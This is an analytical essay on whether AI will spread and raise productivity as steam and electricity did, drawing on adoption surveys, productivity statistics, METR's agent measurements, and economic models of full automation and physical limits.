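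Suppose a bank pays 1 cent to have a general model read a document, and could cut that to 0.1 cents with a small model that costs $36,000 to build and test. The small model pays for itself after 4 million documents. If the price of the general model then halves, the bank needs 9 million documents to break even. Small models therefore suit large, repetitive jobs that don't change much, and falling prices for general models keep reducing the number of jobs that justify building one.

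These numbers are only illustrative, and Barnett reasons about costs without measured comparisons. General models also don't have to use all their capacity on every task. Drexler himself cites a design that activates only the parts of a network needed for the task. Such a network can be 100 to 1,000 times larger with little extra computation, which removes part of the small model's advantage.

Accuracy can be a better reason to specialise. AlphaFold, which was trained on a database of known protein structures, is the clearest case. A system with one stable job is also easier to test before release than a general one, which may matter more than price for a medical device or a train's brakes. Few office tasks have a comparable set of solved examples or need as much testing, so general models have more of an advantage there.

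### General models as agents

AI companies now also run general models as agents that work through long tasks by themselves. The most widely quoted measure of this ability is METR's time horizon. Testers record how long skilled people take to do each task, and METR then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take people five hours, however long the model itself takes.

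*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. The length of these tasks has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. If that continued for another year, models could do tasks that take a person about ten weeks.

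There are good reasons to be careful with these figures. In March 2026, METR warned in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that its tasks were becoming too easy for the best models, so the estimates depended more on how analysts processed the data. Correcting one mistake had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR also notes on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models. The November update added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

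The tasks are also tidier than most work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that tests a computer can mark tend to leave out messy jobs. He compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that the models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than the trend implied. This may be because real projects are harder to specify than test questions. But the tasks that staff give to AI also change as they learn what it can do, so the comparison isn't exact.

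METR's new tests of judgement are more relevant to whether services need an agent to coordinate them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So general models are strongest at work that is easy to check, and a chain of bounded services could also do that work. They are weaker at choosing a direction or recognising a good idea, which is much of what the drug company would want from a coordinator.

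Dividing long jobs into checked steps can also make today's models more reliable. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at a task that would take a person 40 hours. If the task consists of ten equal steps that fail independently, the model must succeed at each step about 93 per cent of the time. If a person checks only the finished work, the model will need two full attempts on average, but checking every step and repeating only the failed ones takes about 7 per cent more work than a single perfect run. This works only if mistakes are visible at each step. An agent that checks its own work well could get the same benefit without a person.

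Anthropic's own researchers still mostly use AI in this supervised way. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers a METR review of the company's internal data between August and October. Staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with help from AI rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Outsiders can't check this account in detail because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Still, the account is significant because these researchers have access to some of the most capable models in the world and strong incentives to automate their own work.

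## Is AI spreading and paying off as earlier general-purpose technologies did?

Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, has reached individual users faster than personal computers or the internet did. Firms have been slower to adopt it. About a fifth of American firms use AI, mostly for a few tasks, and economists disagree about whether it has raised national productivity. Computers had a similar record in the 1980s, before they paid off, but a technology that was going to disappoint would also have a similar record at this stage.

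### The three marks of a general-purpose technology

Economists who build on Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's work identify a general-purpose technology by its wide use, its continued improvement, and further invention in the industries that use it. These signs are usually clear only decades later. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, looked for an earlier sign in job advertisements, because a firm that plans to use a new technology has to hire people who understand it.

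They used online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 to compare 21 technologies that had attracted excitement, including blockchain, 3D printing, robotics and machine learning (methods by which computers learn patterns from data). They measured wide use by how evenly each technology's advertisements were spread across industries, and continued improvement by how many of those advertisements were for research jobs. To measure invention by users, they checked how evenly the research jobs were spread across industries.

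Machine learning had the most advertisements for research jobs of any technology on the list, and they were the most evenly spread across industries. It ranked fifth for wide use, behind telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and a way of structuring software. It would have ranked low in 2010, when few industries were hiring for it.

The test only ranks technologies against one another. Goldfarb and colleagues note that nobody has set a threshold for a general-purpose technology, so the test can't show that even the top-ranked one qualifies. Their measures did help predict which technologies would gain patents five years later, which suggests that the advertisements reflected real plans. The result also helps in judging narrow AI, because most of the machine learning systems that firms hired people to build in the 2010s performed a single task, such as spotting fraud or forecasting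 sales.

In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, whose study supplied Acemoglu's figure for the tasks AI could affect, estimated that a large language model alone could greatly speed up about 15 per cent of American workers' tasks without lowering quality. With software built around the model, the share rose to between 47 and 56 per cent. More than two-thirds of the potential therefore depended on products that other people had yet to develop, which is the third mark of a general-purpose technology. These are judgements about what the models could do, so they don't show that anyone will build or buy the software.

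US Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think AI now appears to have all three marks of a general-purpose technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they point to growing adoption, rapidly improving models and a stream of related products such as coding assistants, search tools and chips. Baily and colleagues reach the same conclusion about generative AI, and add that it is also a new method of inventing.

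The evidence that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies is strongest for its continued improvement. It is weaker for invention by users, because inventions such as coding assistants and chips come mostly from the technology industry. A builder or a hospital supplier redesigning its products around AI would be the equivalent of a lathe maker redesigning its machines around electric motors.

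### How fast is AI spreading?

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measured the adoption of generative AI and earlier technologies from the launch of each one's first mass-market product. About 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Adoption had reached about 20 per cent for the internet after two years and for personal computers after three. At work, generative AI spread about as fast as the personal computer. Electricity spread far more slowly, and only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light by 1899, twenty years after Thomas Edison demonstrated his lamp.

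Cost explains part of the difference. A family that wanted electric light needed a power station nearby and wires in the walls, and early personal computers were expensive. Anyone who already had a phone or a computer could try ChatGPT for free in a few minutes.

The best figures for firms come from a survey the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether it used AI in any business function (Federal Reserve staff, 2026). Figures from before and after the change therefore can't be joined into one series. On the old question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025 (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). On the new one, it rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026. That is equivalent to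 about 35 per cent a year, roughly half the earlier pace.

The share of firms using AI has not risen smoothly. It moved between 17 and 20 per cent from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Firms have become better at predicting their own use. In 2023 they expected much faster growth than they achieved. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to government research described by TechInformed, a trade publication.

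The share of firms using AI differs greatly from the share of workers using it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, counts firms using AI in several ways. The table compares its figures with Allen's for individuals.

| What the survey counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in a business function | 18% | November 2025 – January 2026 |
| The same, with firms weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 – January 2026 |
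| Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks | 23% | November 2025 – January 2026 |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 41% | November 2025 – January 2026 |
| Individuals who use generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 |

The two figures of 41 per cent don't fit together well. If AI is used only in firms that employ 41 per cent of workers, everyone in those firms would have to use it for 41 per cent of all workers to be users. Managers probably don't know about all the AI their staff use, although the surveys also differ in whom they ask and what they count as AI.

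Of the firms using AI in the Census Bureau's data, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, and 2 per cent of firms reported that it had reduced employment.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives and also found that adoption was widespread but shallow, with most firms mainly buying subscriptions. The median firm had 118 employees and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. A firm that matched both figures would spend about $300 per employee.

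AI's spread is hard to compare fairly with electricity's because the adoption figures for AI don't measure how much firms use it. American factories didn't get a quarter of their driving power from electric motors until 1909, 26 years after manufacturers first used electric drive. AI reached 22 per cent of firms less than four years after ChatGPT's release, but a firm counts as an AI user even if only one person drafts advertisements with it. A fair comparison would use the share of all work that AI does, which no official statistic measures. The American national accounts don't even have a separate line for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*).

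Estimates of how fast AI has spread also depend on the starting date. Goldfarb and colleagues date the commercial promise of deep learning to 2012, when it did strikingly well in an image-recognition contest. From then, AI took about fourteen years to reach a fifth of firms.

### From faster tasks to higher profits

AI has spread furthest in programming, where studies show how gains on individual tasks can shrink at the level of the firm. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues reported that merged code per developer, meaning code that colleagues had accepted into the product, doubled at one firm. In September, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent.

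A weak link could explain the gap between coding activity and releases. Suppose coding was 36 per cent of the work in a release and everything else, such as deciding what to build, testing and fixing faults, took as long as before. Making coding 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180 per cent, would then raise releases by 30 per cent. The true gain may be smaller than it looks if the extra coding activity did not produce as much extra useful code, or larger if a release now contains more than it used to.

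Most firms do not report higher profits from AI. The consulting firm McKinsey found in August 2026 that 37 per cent of firms saw any effect of AI on their profits, the same share as a year earlier, although more firms were using it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*, nearly 6,000 took part, and more than 90 per cent saw no measurable effect on employment. Most saw none on productivity either.

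Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues were more hopeful. On average, they credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8 per cent in 2025 and expected a 3 per cent rise in 2026. A few large gains could produce such averages even if most firms gained nothing. The reported gains were also larger than the firms' revenues implied. Revenue may take time to reflect better work, but people can also overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's experiment with programmers showed.

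The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that, in transcripts of companies' earnings calls with investors, about 95 per cent of the sentences linking AI to productivity described gains still to come. Executives have an obvious reason to sound optimistic on those calls.

The Census Bureau's working paper found that firms using AI more widely performed better commercially. AI may pay off once a firm uses it in many places, or successful firms may have more money to spend on it. The survey can't separate these two explanations.

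### Does productivity dip first?

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the J-curve for AI. This preliminary study is based on Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021. Most of the AI it covers was narrow, such as software that inspects products or predicts demand.

Factories that used more AI were initially less productive. Total factor productivity was 1.33 per cent lower in factories that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between factories) on the researchers' index of AI use. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and struggling firms might be keener to try it. The researchers therefore made a second estimate using only the differences in AI use that came from whether a factory had people with AI skills, which suggested a productivity loss of about 44 per cent.

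A loss of 44 per cent would ruin many factories, and McElheran and colleagues don't treat it as typical. They think it applies to factories that adopted AI because they happened to have the skills and would otherwise have waited. The estimate may be too high even for those factories, because the method works only if having AI skills affects productivity solely through AI adoption, which is hard to guarantee.

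Early adopters later grew faster on average than other manufacturers, particularly if they were young. Among younger factories, those with AI use one standard deviation higher had about 2 per cent more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, the same difference went with 0.8 per cent growth in employment, while manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 per cent. These results cover only surviving businesses, so they leave out any that closed partly because of AI. The data also can't show when the typical adopter began to see a net gain.

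McElheran and colleagues found that factories' early productivity losses after adopting AI were real. In the original J-curve argument, productivity seems to fall largely because statisticians miss the investment. The factories that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older factories also dropped management practices that had worked well, which explains about half of their productivity loss. The 1890s mill owners who put motors next to their old steam engines avoided this kind of disruption but gained little.

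Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, reached a compatible result for a wider range of AI, from machine learning to agents. They measured each firm's AI investment by how many workers with AI skills it employed. Firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not over the previous decade. In *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina puts the difference at about one percentage point a year between 2018 and 2024 for publicly listed firms whose AI investment was one standard deviation higher, and says the gain built up gradually.

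The gains came mainly from jobs that added to the firm's own lasting knowledge, such as building systems that record how its experts make decisions. That fits the history of electric motors. But a firm that hires many AI specialists may also be well managed in other ways, so good management probably explains some of the percentage-point gain.

### The national figures

American labour productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than in the decade before it. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) report the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest figures for nonfarm businesses, released in November.

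| Period | Growth in output per hour (per cent a year) |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

The increase in productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent is as large as computing's whole contribution in 1974–90, and larger than steam's in its best decades. But productivity growth has fallen since 2024, while AI use has spread. The faster growth also began three years before ChatGPT, and Carollo and colleagues conclude that it mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

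Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who proposed the J-curve, disagrees. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his claim from February that the economy was moving into the "harvest phase", when earlier investments start to bring returns. He based this on the data then available for 2025. In the November revision, growth in 2025 was nearly a full percentage point below growth in 2024, which weakens the case that the harvest began in 2025.

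Total factor productivity is stronger evidence for the sceptics. Adjusted for how intensively firms use their equipment and workers, it grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed. In an analysis reported in Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026), Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, finds that firms are producing more per hour by using existing factories, servers and hotel rooms more fully. Industries that use a lot of AI have faster productivity growth, but they already did before the pandemic.

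Some of this evidence against AI is weaker than it seems. Growth accounting counts the extra output from new data centres as capital deepening, so AI could raise output per hour while total factor productivity stayed flat. More than half of computing's contribution in 1996–2001 came through capital deepening. Tedeschi's examples of fuller use include clusters of AI chips, which firms may be using more because people want more AI. His comparison with the years before the pandemic is harder to answer.

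Industry comparisons show only a loose link between AI use and recent productivity growth. For the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a Washington research organisation, Chad Syverson compared each sector's AI use with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. Sectors that used more AI had larger increases on average, but he couldn't rule out chance. Retail was a large exception, with a big increase despite using little AI. Excluding retail more than doubled the strength of the link, but Syverson warned against dropping a sector because it doesn't fit the pattern. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the recent gains and that AI adoption explains little of the change.

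The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, is the most promising place to look for productivity gains from AI. According to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), its output per worker rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 per cent in the whole economy. The sector's growth was about 6 points above its average of 7.7 per cent since 2010.

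The sector employs 1.8 per cent of workers, who produced about four times the national average in 2024, so it supplies about 7 per cent of output. Six extra points of growth there would add roughly 0.4 percentage points to national growth in output per worker, about what steam added in its best decades. But the sector also sells computing power to the firms that develop and run AI, so some of its growth comes from demand for AI and doesn't show that its customers have become more productive.

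### Narrow AI or general models?

Most of the recent evidence, including the adoption surveys and the programming studies, concerns general language models that people direct. It helps test whether AI follows the path of earlier general-purpose technologies, but provides little evidence on whether narrow systems alone could do the same. The studies of job advertisements and manufacturers are better evidence on narrow AI.

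According to the newsletter geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Daniel Rock, another of the economists behind the J-curve, thinks some of the recent productivity growth probably comes from the narrow machine learning of the 2010s. He considers generative AI still too new to have much effect. On this view, narrow systems took about a decade to raise productivity, and the gains from general models are still to come.

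Tedeschi's finding that industries with a lot of AI were already growing faster before the pandemic fits this idea, since those industries also adopted machine learning early. It fits equally well with the simpler explanation that software and finance adopt every new technology early and have always improved quickly. Babina and her co-authors found no link between AI investment and productivity growth in the earlier decade, when firms mainly bought narrow systems. This counts partly against Rock, but it doesn't rule out gains that arrived only in recent years. If machine learning did help before 2019, the effect was small, since national productivity grew only 1.5 per cent a year in 2007–19.

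## Where does the comparison with steam and electricity break down?

The comparison is weakest where AI might take over work that people did to put steam and electricity to use, including deciding what to use them for and redesigning workplaces around them. It holds best for the things that slow every technology down, such as laws, buildings, habits and the need to experiment.

### AI as normal technology

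The fullest defence of the comparison is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can control, and that it will change the economy only as fast as people and institutions adapt, which they expect to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor.

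The development and spread of AI can be divided into three stages: methods, applications and adoption. A large language model is a method. A program that uses one to help people write code is an application. Adoption begins when people and firms decide to use that program. Getting the full benefit may also require firms to reorganise and governments to change the law. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden rise in output.

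The gap between AI methods and their adoption is widest where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complicated models fail in ways that tests miss. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool looked accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

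The need to learn from real experience also slows applications down. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them practise freely on public roads.

As machines take over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to directing and checking AI. Directing means specifying exactly what a customer wants, which is a surprisingly large part of any software project. Checking includes audits, monitoring, and automatic stops like those regulators imposed on stock markets after the "flash crash" of 2010, but rarely requires people to approve every decision. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, compares this future with the internet. Most office work now depends on the internet,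 which would have sounded absurd when it began, but he thinks the internet has had only a small effect on productivity.

National figures are consistent with this view. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in 2026 that, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5 per cent. But a slow start is weak evidence. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike past technologies.

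The objection doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, which is about causes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that many of the limits on AI lie outside the systems, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. People who expect faster change can reply that many of those limits come from work that people do, and that AI may learn to do that work too.

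### Replacing human judgement

When earlier machines took over one kind of work, people moved to work that needed more judgement. If AI can also do that work, they may have no other work to move to.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI alone will rarely do much better than people using AI. Chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation, but they think few real tasks resemble it. For instance, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. They also argue that a task loses value once machines do it cheaply, so people shift to work that machines can't yet do, including tasks that may not exist today.

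Tests of AI often leave out judgement. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and much of a lawyer's work is drafting and strategy. Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI cannot fully do any job that existed in 2022. Narayanan adds that forecasters expect the number of radiologists to grow for decades, apparently not because they are better than AI at any known skill. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

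These are facts about today's systems and jobs, and AI may improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's own list of ways to control AI includes language models that judge whether another system's plan is safe, and simple AI systems that oversee more capable ones. If machines can do much of the checking, it isn't a secure source of jobs. Even if people keep doing it, one person might direct and check work that used to take ten people. Output would have to rise tenfold to keep all ten employed. Demand for software might grow that much, but demand for payroll processing almost certainly won't.

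### Doing the redesign

Engineers and managers had to work out new factory layouts over decades because electric motors could not do it for them. An AI system, by contrast, might plan a new way of working, write the software that connects it to a firm's old records, and teach the staff to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of what a firm knows isn't written down, so an AI system may have to learn it separately inside each organisation. Better planning also can't remove delays caused by rules or by the need for people to agree. They point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives another example. The American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its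 trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

People still do much of the work of fitting AI to businesses. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

Even so, AI could remove part of the delay. Suppose an industry would need eight years to design and test new methods, then 12 more to replace equipment, change rules and persuade people. If AI made the design and testing ten times as fast, the total would fall from 20 years to about 13. New firms could move faster because they have no old layout to replace, as new factories adopted unit drive more readily. A capable general agent would therefore probably spread faster than electric motors did. It could spread within a year or two only in industries such as software, where little besides the design has to change.

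### One system for many tasks

Toolmakers had to redesign lathes, looms and presses separately for electric motors, whereas a language model can summarise a contract and then write a program without being redesigned. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of progress in computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each step reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. Machine learning let programmers supply examples instead of writing out rules, and large language models have made a translation program almost trivial to build.

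Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, think AI is more like the invention of writing than the steam engine, because it can enter customer service, education and research at once. They cite a test in which an AI system checked non-disclosure agreements for risks with 94 per cent accuracy in 26 seconds, while twenty experienced lawyers averaged 85 per cent and 92 minutes.

But a model that can do a task still needs more work before it becomes a product people can rely on. Social media recommendation systems use increasingly general learning methods, but companies still surround them with something like a million lines of other code. Reviewing non-disclosure agreements is an easy case because lawyers largely agree on the risks they contain, whereas they often disagree about the best strategy for a lawsuit. Mistakes also do more harm in some industries than in others, so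 each industry has to find out for itself how far to trust the system.

Generality is still the best supported of the claimed differences because people can already observe it. A general model that only answers requests has this advantage too, so the difference doesn't depend on a general agent.

### Copying and self-improvement

A company can run as many copies of a trained AI system as it has computers for, whereas the Lowell mill had to train every weaver. Fang and colleagues contrast steam power, which took decades to spread, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months.

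Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is different from use. ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. The August 2024 survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

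These figures show that habits change slowly, but product design can remove some of the delay. Use of the reasoning models rose sharply once ChatGPT began choosing a model automatically. The figures also describe people adopting a tool, whereas a firm that could replace a whole department with copies of one system would not have to wait for thousands of employees to change their habits. It would, however, need a system that could work without those employees.

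AI might also help to improve itself, which no steam engine did. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Growth 500 times as fast as 5 per cent a year is a 26-fold increase each year. If AI did 1 per cent as much research thinking as all human researchers this year and grew at that rate, it would do about a quarter as much as people next year and about six times as much the year after.

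Narayanan and Kapoor think that self-improving AI would still face outside limits, such as slow experiments, but they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. Anthropic's own estimate that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research gives some reason to doubt that judgement.

### When no essential task needs people

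Economic models give very different results when AI can do every essential task and when it can do only most of them. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies the first case. He assumes that AI eventually learns to do every kind of work, including physical work done through machines, and that the supply of computing power, or compute, keeps growing without limit. For each task,

amount done = work by people + (compute used ÷ compute needed for one unit of the task)

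Suppose 100 workers make a product that needs one unit of design and one of building. Each worker can do one unit of either a year, so without AI they make 50 products a year. AI uses one unit of compute to do a unit of design and four to do a unit of building. The table compares AI that can only design with AI that can do both. Wages are in products per worker.

| Units of compute | Output if AI can only design | Wage | Output if AI can do both | Wage | Workers' share of income if AI can do both |
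|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 280 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 2,080 | 0.8 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 20,080 | 0.8 | 0.4% |

If AI can only design, everybody moves to building and output doubles. More compute then adds nothing, because the number of people limits output, and people earn all the income. If AI can design and build, output grows almost in proportion to compute. A builder's wage stays at 0.8 of a product, because four units of compute can replace a builder and each unit can make a fifth of a product. Nearly all the growth in income goes to the owners of computers.

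This simplified example matches Restrepo's general results. Growth eventually depends on how fast compute grows, wages stop rising with output, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. Workers as a group still earn at least as much as before AI, provided that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. They could earn less if people have to compete with machines for land or energy, although Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

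His results hold even if AI doesn't take over all work. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. His possible examples of bottleneck work include energy, food and logistics. Live entertainment and hospitality may be supplementary, in which case people could keep doing them without holding back growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, growth eventually slows to a crawl if people permanently do 3 per cent of tasks, because every task is essential.

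Growth could be extremely fast. Restrepo cites figures that show the world's computing capacity rising a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 per cent a year. If output grew at that rate, it would nearly reach the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth. If AI also did all scientific research, output would grow faster than compute by a factor of 1 + 1/β, where β again measures how much harder ideas become to find. With a β of 3, that means about 40 per cent a year. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so the growth rate wouldn't keep rising. It could if the economy spent part of its output on computers and research made that spending ever more productive.

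There is some reason to doubt that compute will grow without limit. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) recall that the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 how regularly coal production had been doubling. He later predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Restrepo, however, puts today's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, far below an estimated long-run limit of 10⁵⁴. That leaves a great deal of room for growth in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will build the computers quickly.

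His model also leaves out the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. If programs are the scarce resource, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and some wages fall suddenly, whereas the change is gradual if compute is scarce. Firms don't spend ten years reorganising or waiting for a regulator in either case. The model is therefore much better evidence about where full automation would lead than about when it would happen.

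Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks human tasks by complexity and assumes that machines gradually take over the more complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and wages may rise indefinitely. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, because displaced workers have too little equipment to work with. The most optimistic scenario resembles the past two centuries, but the new jobs created in that time can't show whether the complexity of human tasks has a limit.

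### Energy, hands and materials

AI looks less powerful than steam partly because it uses energy and doesn't supply any. Steam engines let factories draw on energy stored in coal instead of relying on rivers, wind and muscles. By 1910 they gave Britain about 130 times as much power as its water wheels and steam engines together had supplied in 1760. AI might help people invent cheaper energy sources, but somebody would still have to build the power stations.

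Unlike steam and electricity, AI does not supply energy, but this matters less than it seems for most jobs because employers today rarely hire people for their muscle power. A fit labourer can keep up about a tenth of a horsepower. Over an eight-hour day that is about 0.6 kilowatt-hours, and that much electricity costs very little. An electrician earns much more than that because finding a fault behind a wall takes good eyes, skilled hands and judgement. If AI could control machines that well, it could replace a great deal of physical labour without any new source of energy.

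Controlling machines that well is hard, however. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that mathematics is often easier for computers than moving about and handling objects. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, cites rough estimates that skilled movement needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, at least a hundred times the 10¹¹ to 10¹³ that language models need for reasoning tasks.

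Bara changes Restrepo's model so that machines can never do some essential physical work. If physical work accounts for half the value of production, workers then keep half of all income instead of a share that shrinks to nothing. With compute growing at 29 per cent a year and the amount of physical work fixed, output would grow by about 14 per cent a year. That is far faster than any rich country has grown. But Bara's formula sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, and most of the evidence suggests that this is too high. At a lower value, growth would eventually fall towards the rate at which physical work improved.

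His numerical example, in which machines take over mental work after about 11 years and physical work after 92, is not a forecast. It covers only about 500,000 workers and treats an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as the total for a year. The important result is that enough growth in compute would eventually automate any physical work that computers can do with a finite amount of compute, however large, but not work they cannot do at all.

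Materials could limit AI even after robots improve. If compute grew by 29 per cent a year, it would increase about 2,000-fold in 30 years. More efficient chips would have to supply most of that increase, or data centres would need enormous amounts of metal, land and electricity.

The industrial revolution drew on several technologies, of which steam was only one. Fisher and Severini describe a related argument by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects each technology to improve quickly and then level off, while new ones keep overall progress going. If he is right about single technologies, AI would eventually level off too. A lasting rise in growth would then need further inventions, though AI could help people make them.

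### Is history a better guide to narrow AI?

If AI differs from steam and electricity mainly in its ability to replace human judgement and redesign work, history should be a better guide to narrow AI than to general agents. Both abilities require a system that can work through unfamiliar problems in many steps. A program that reads X-rays can't reorganise a hospital, so doctors and managers would still do much of the work of reorganising around it, as factory engineers did for electric motors. The factories that lost productivity after adopting mostly narrow AI support this inference, since they also had to go through a difficult adjustment.

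The inference fails if separate services together cover every essential task, including connecting the services. Restrepo's equation requires only that machines can do each kind of work affordably, so output would keep growing with compute even if no single system could do everything. If only people could connect the services, their time would still limit output.

The comparison also breaks down, to a lesser degree, when general models provide the services, because an engineer can use a programming service to write the software that connects two others. People would still set the goals and make the final decisions, but the redesign could take much less time than it did with electricity. The forty-year delay in American factories is therefore a poor forecast even for AI without a general agent.

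Legal and physical limits would slow a general agent too, so the effects of AI might differ more between industries than between kinds of system. A software company using bounded services could reorganise faster than any nineteenth-century mill, while a hospital with a general agent would still have to wait for clinical trials to finish.
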